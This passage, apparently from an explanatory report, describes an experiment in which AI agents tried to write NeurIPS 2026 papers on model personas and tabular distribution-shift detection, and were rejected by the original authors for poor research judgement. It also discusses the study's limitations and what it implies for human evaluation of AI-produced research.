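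They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was given before. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, extra computing power for experiments, and internet access. It could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to several AI reviewers.

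The agents did all the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the software that ran them. They repaired computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and surveyed the literature. This work impressed both original authors, who also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

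The agents' main failures were in judgement. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Within 14 hours, the other agent had considered six approaches and discarded them all after small tests, mostly on artificial changes to the data. It then argued that no signal inside the model could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed this paper, called the inference "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, and neither started again with a different approach.

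The agents' own reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later found most serious, such as the hand-picked personality traits in the personas paper, but listed them alongside many minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. One of the external AI reviewers recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

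A critical evaluator can stop a bad paper without helping the generator write a good one. The experiment also does not show that this evaluator was accurate, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. To measure how often it correctly accepts good papers, Kirgis and colleagues would have needed to have it review some.

The results have several possible explanations besides a lack of research ability. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. The software bug forced one agent to restart 14 times and the other five times, and each restart erased some of the agent's context. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting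 that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, a view that could have affected the study's design and interpretation.

They addressed some of these concerns by repeating the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. That agent used more realistic data, but it made many of the same mistakes and used up its whole model budget in just over two days. They also published the expert reviews so that others can judge them.

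Two cases provide very little evidence about how often agents would succeed. Agents that could answer half of such questions would still fail on both of two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time, and agents that could answer 78% would do so about 5% of the time. The detailed records are more informative. They show that an agent can run hundreds of experiments competently and still choose the wrong ones, and that two different systems failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models.

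The experiment neither confirms nor refutes the argument by Bowkis and colleagues, because the reviewers easily recognised the papers as bad. It fits Carlsmith's view that people can judge empirical research, but these reviewers were unusually well qualified, having already spent months on the same question. A developer that used agents to save researchers' time could not expect to find such reviewers for every result.
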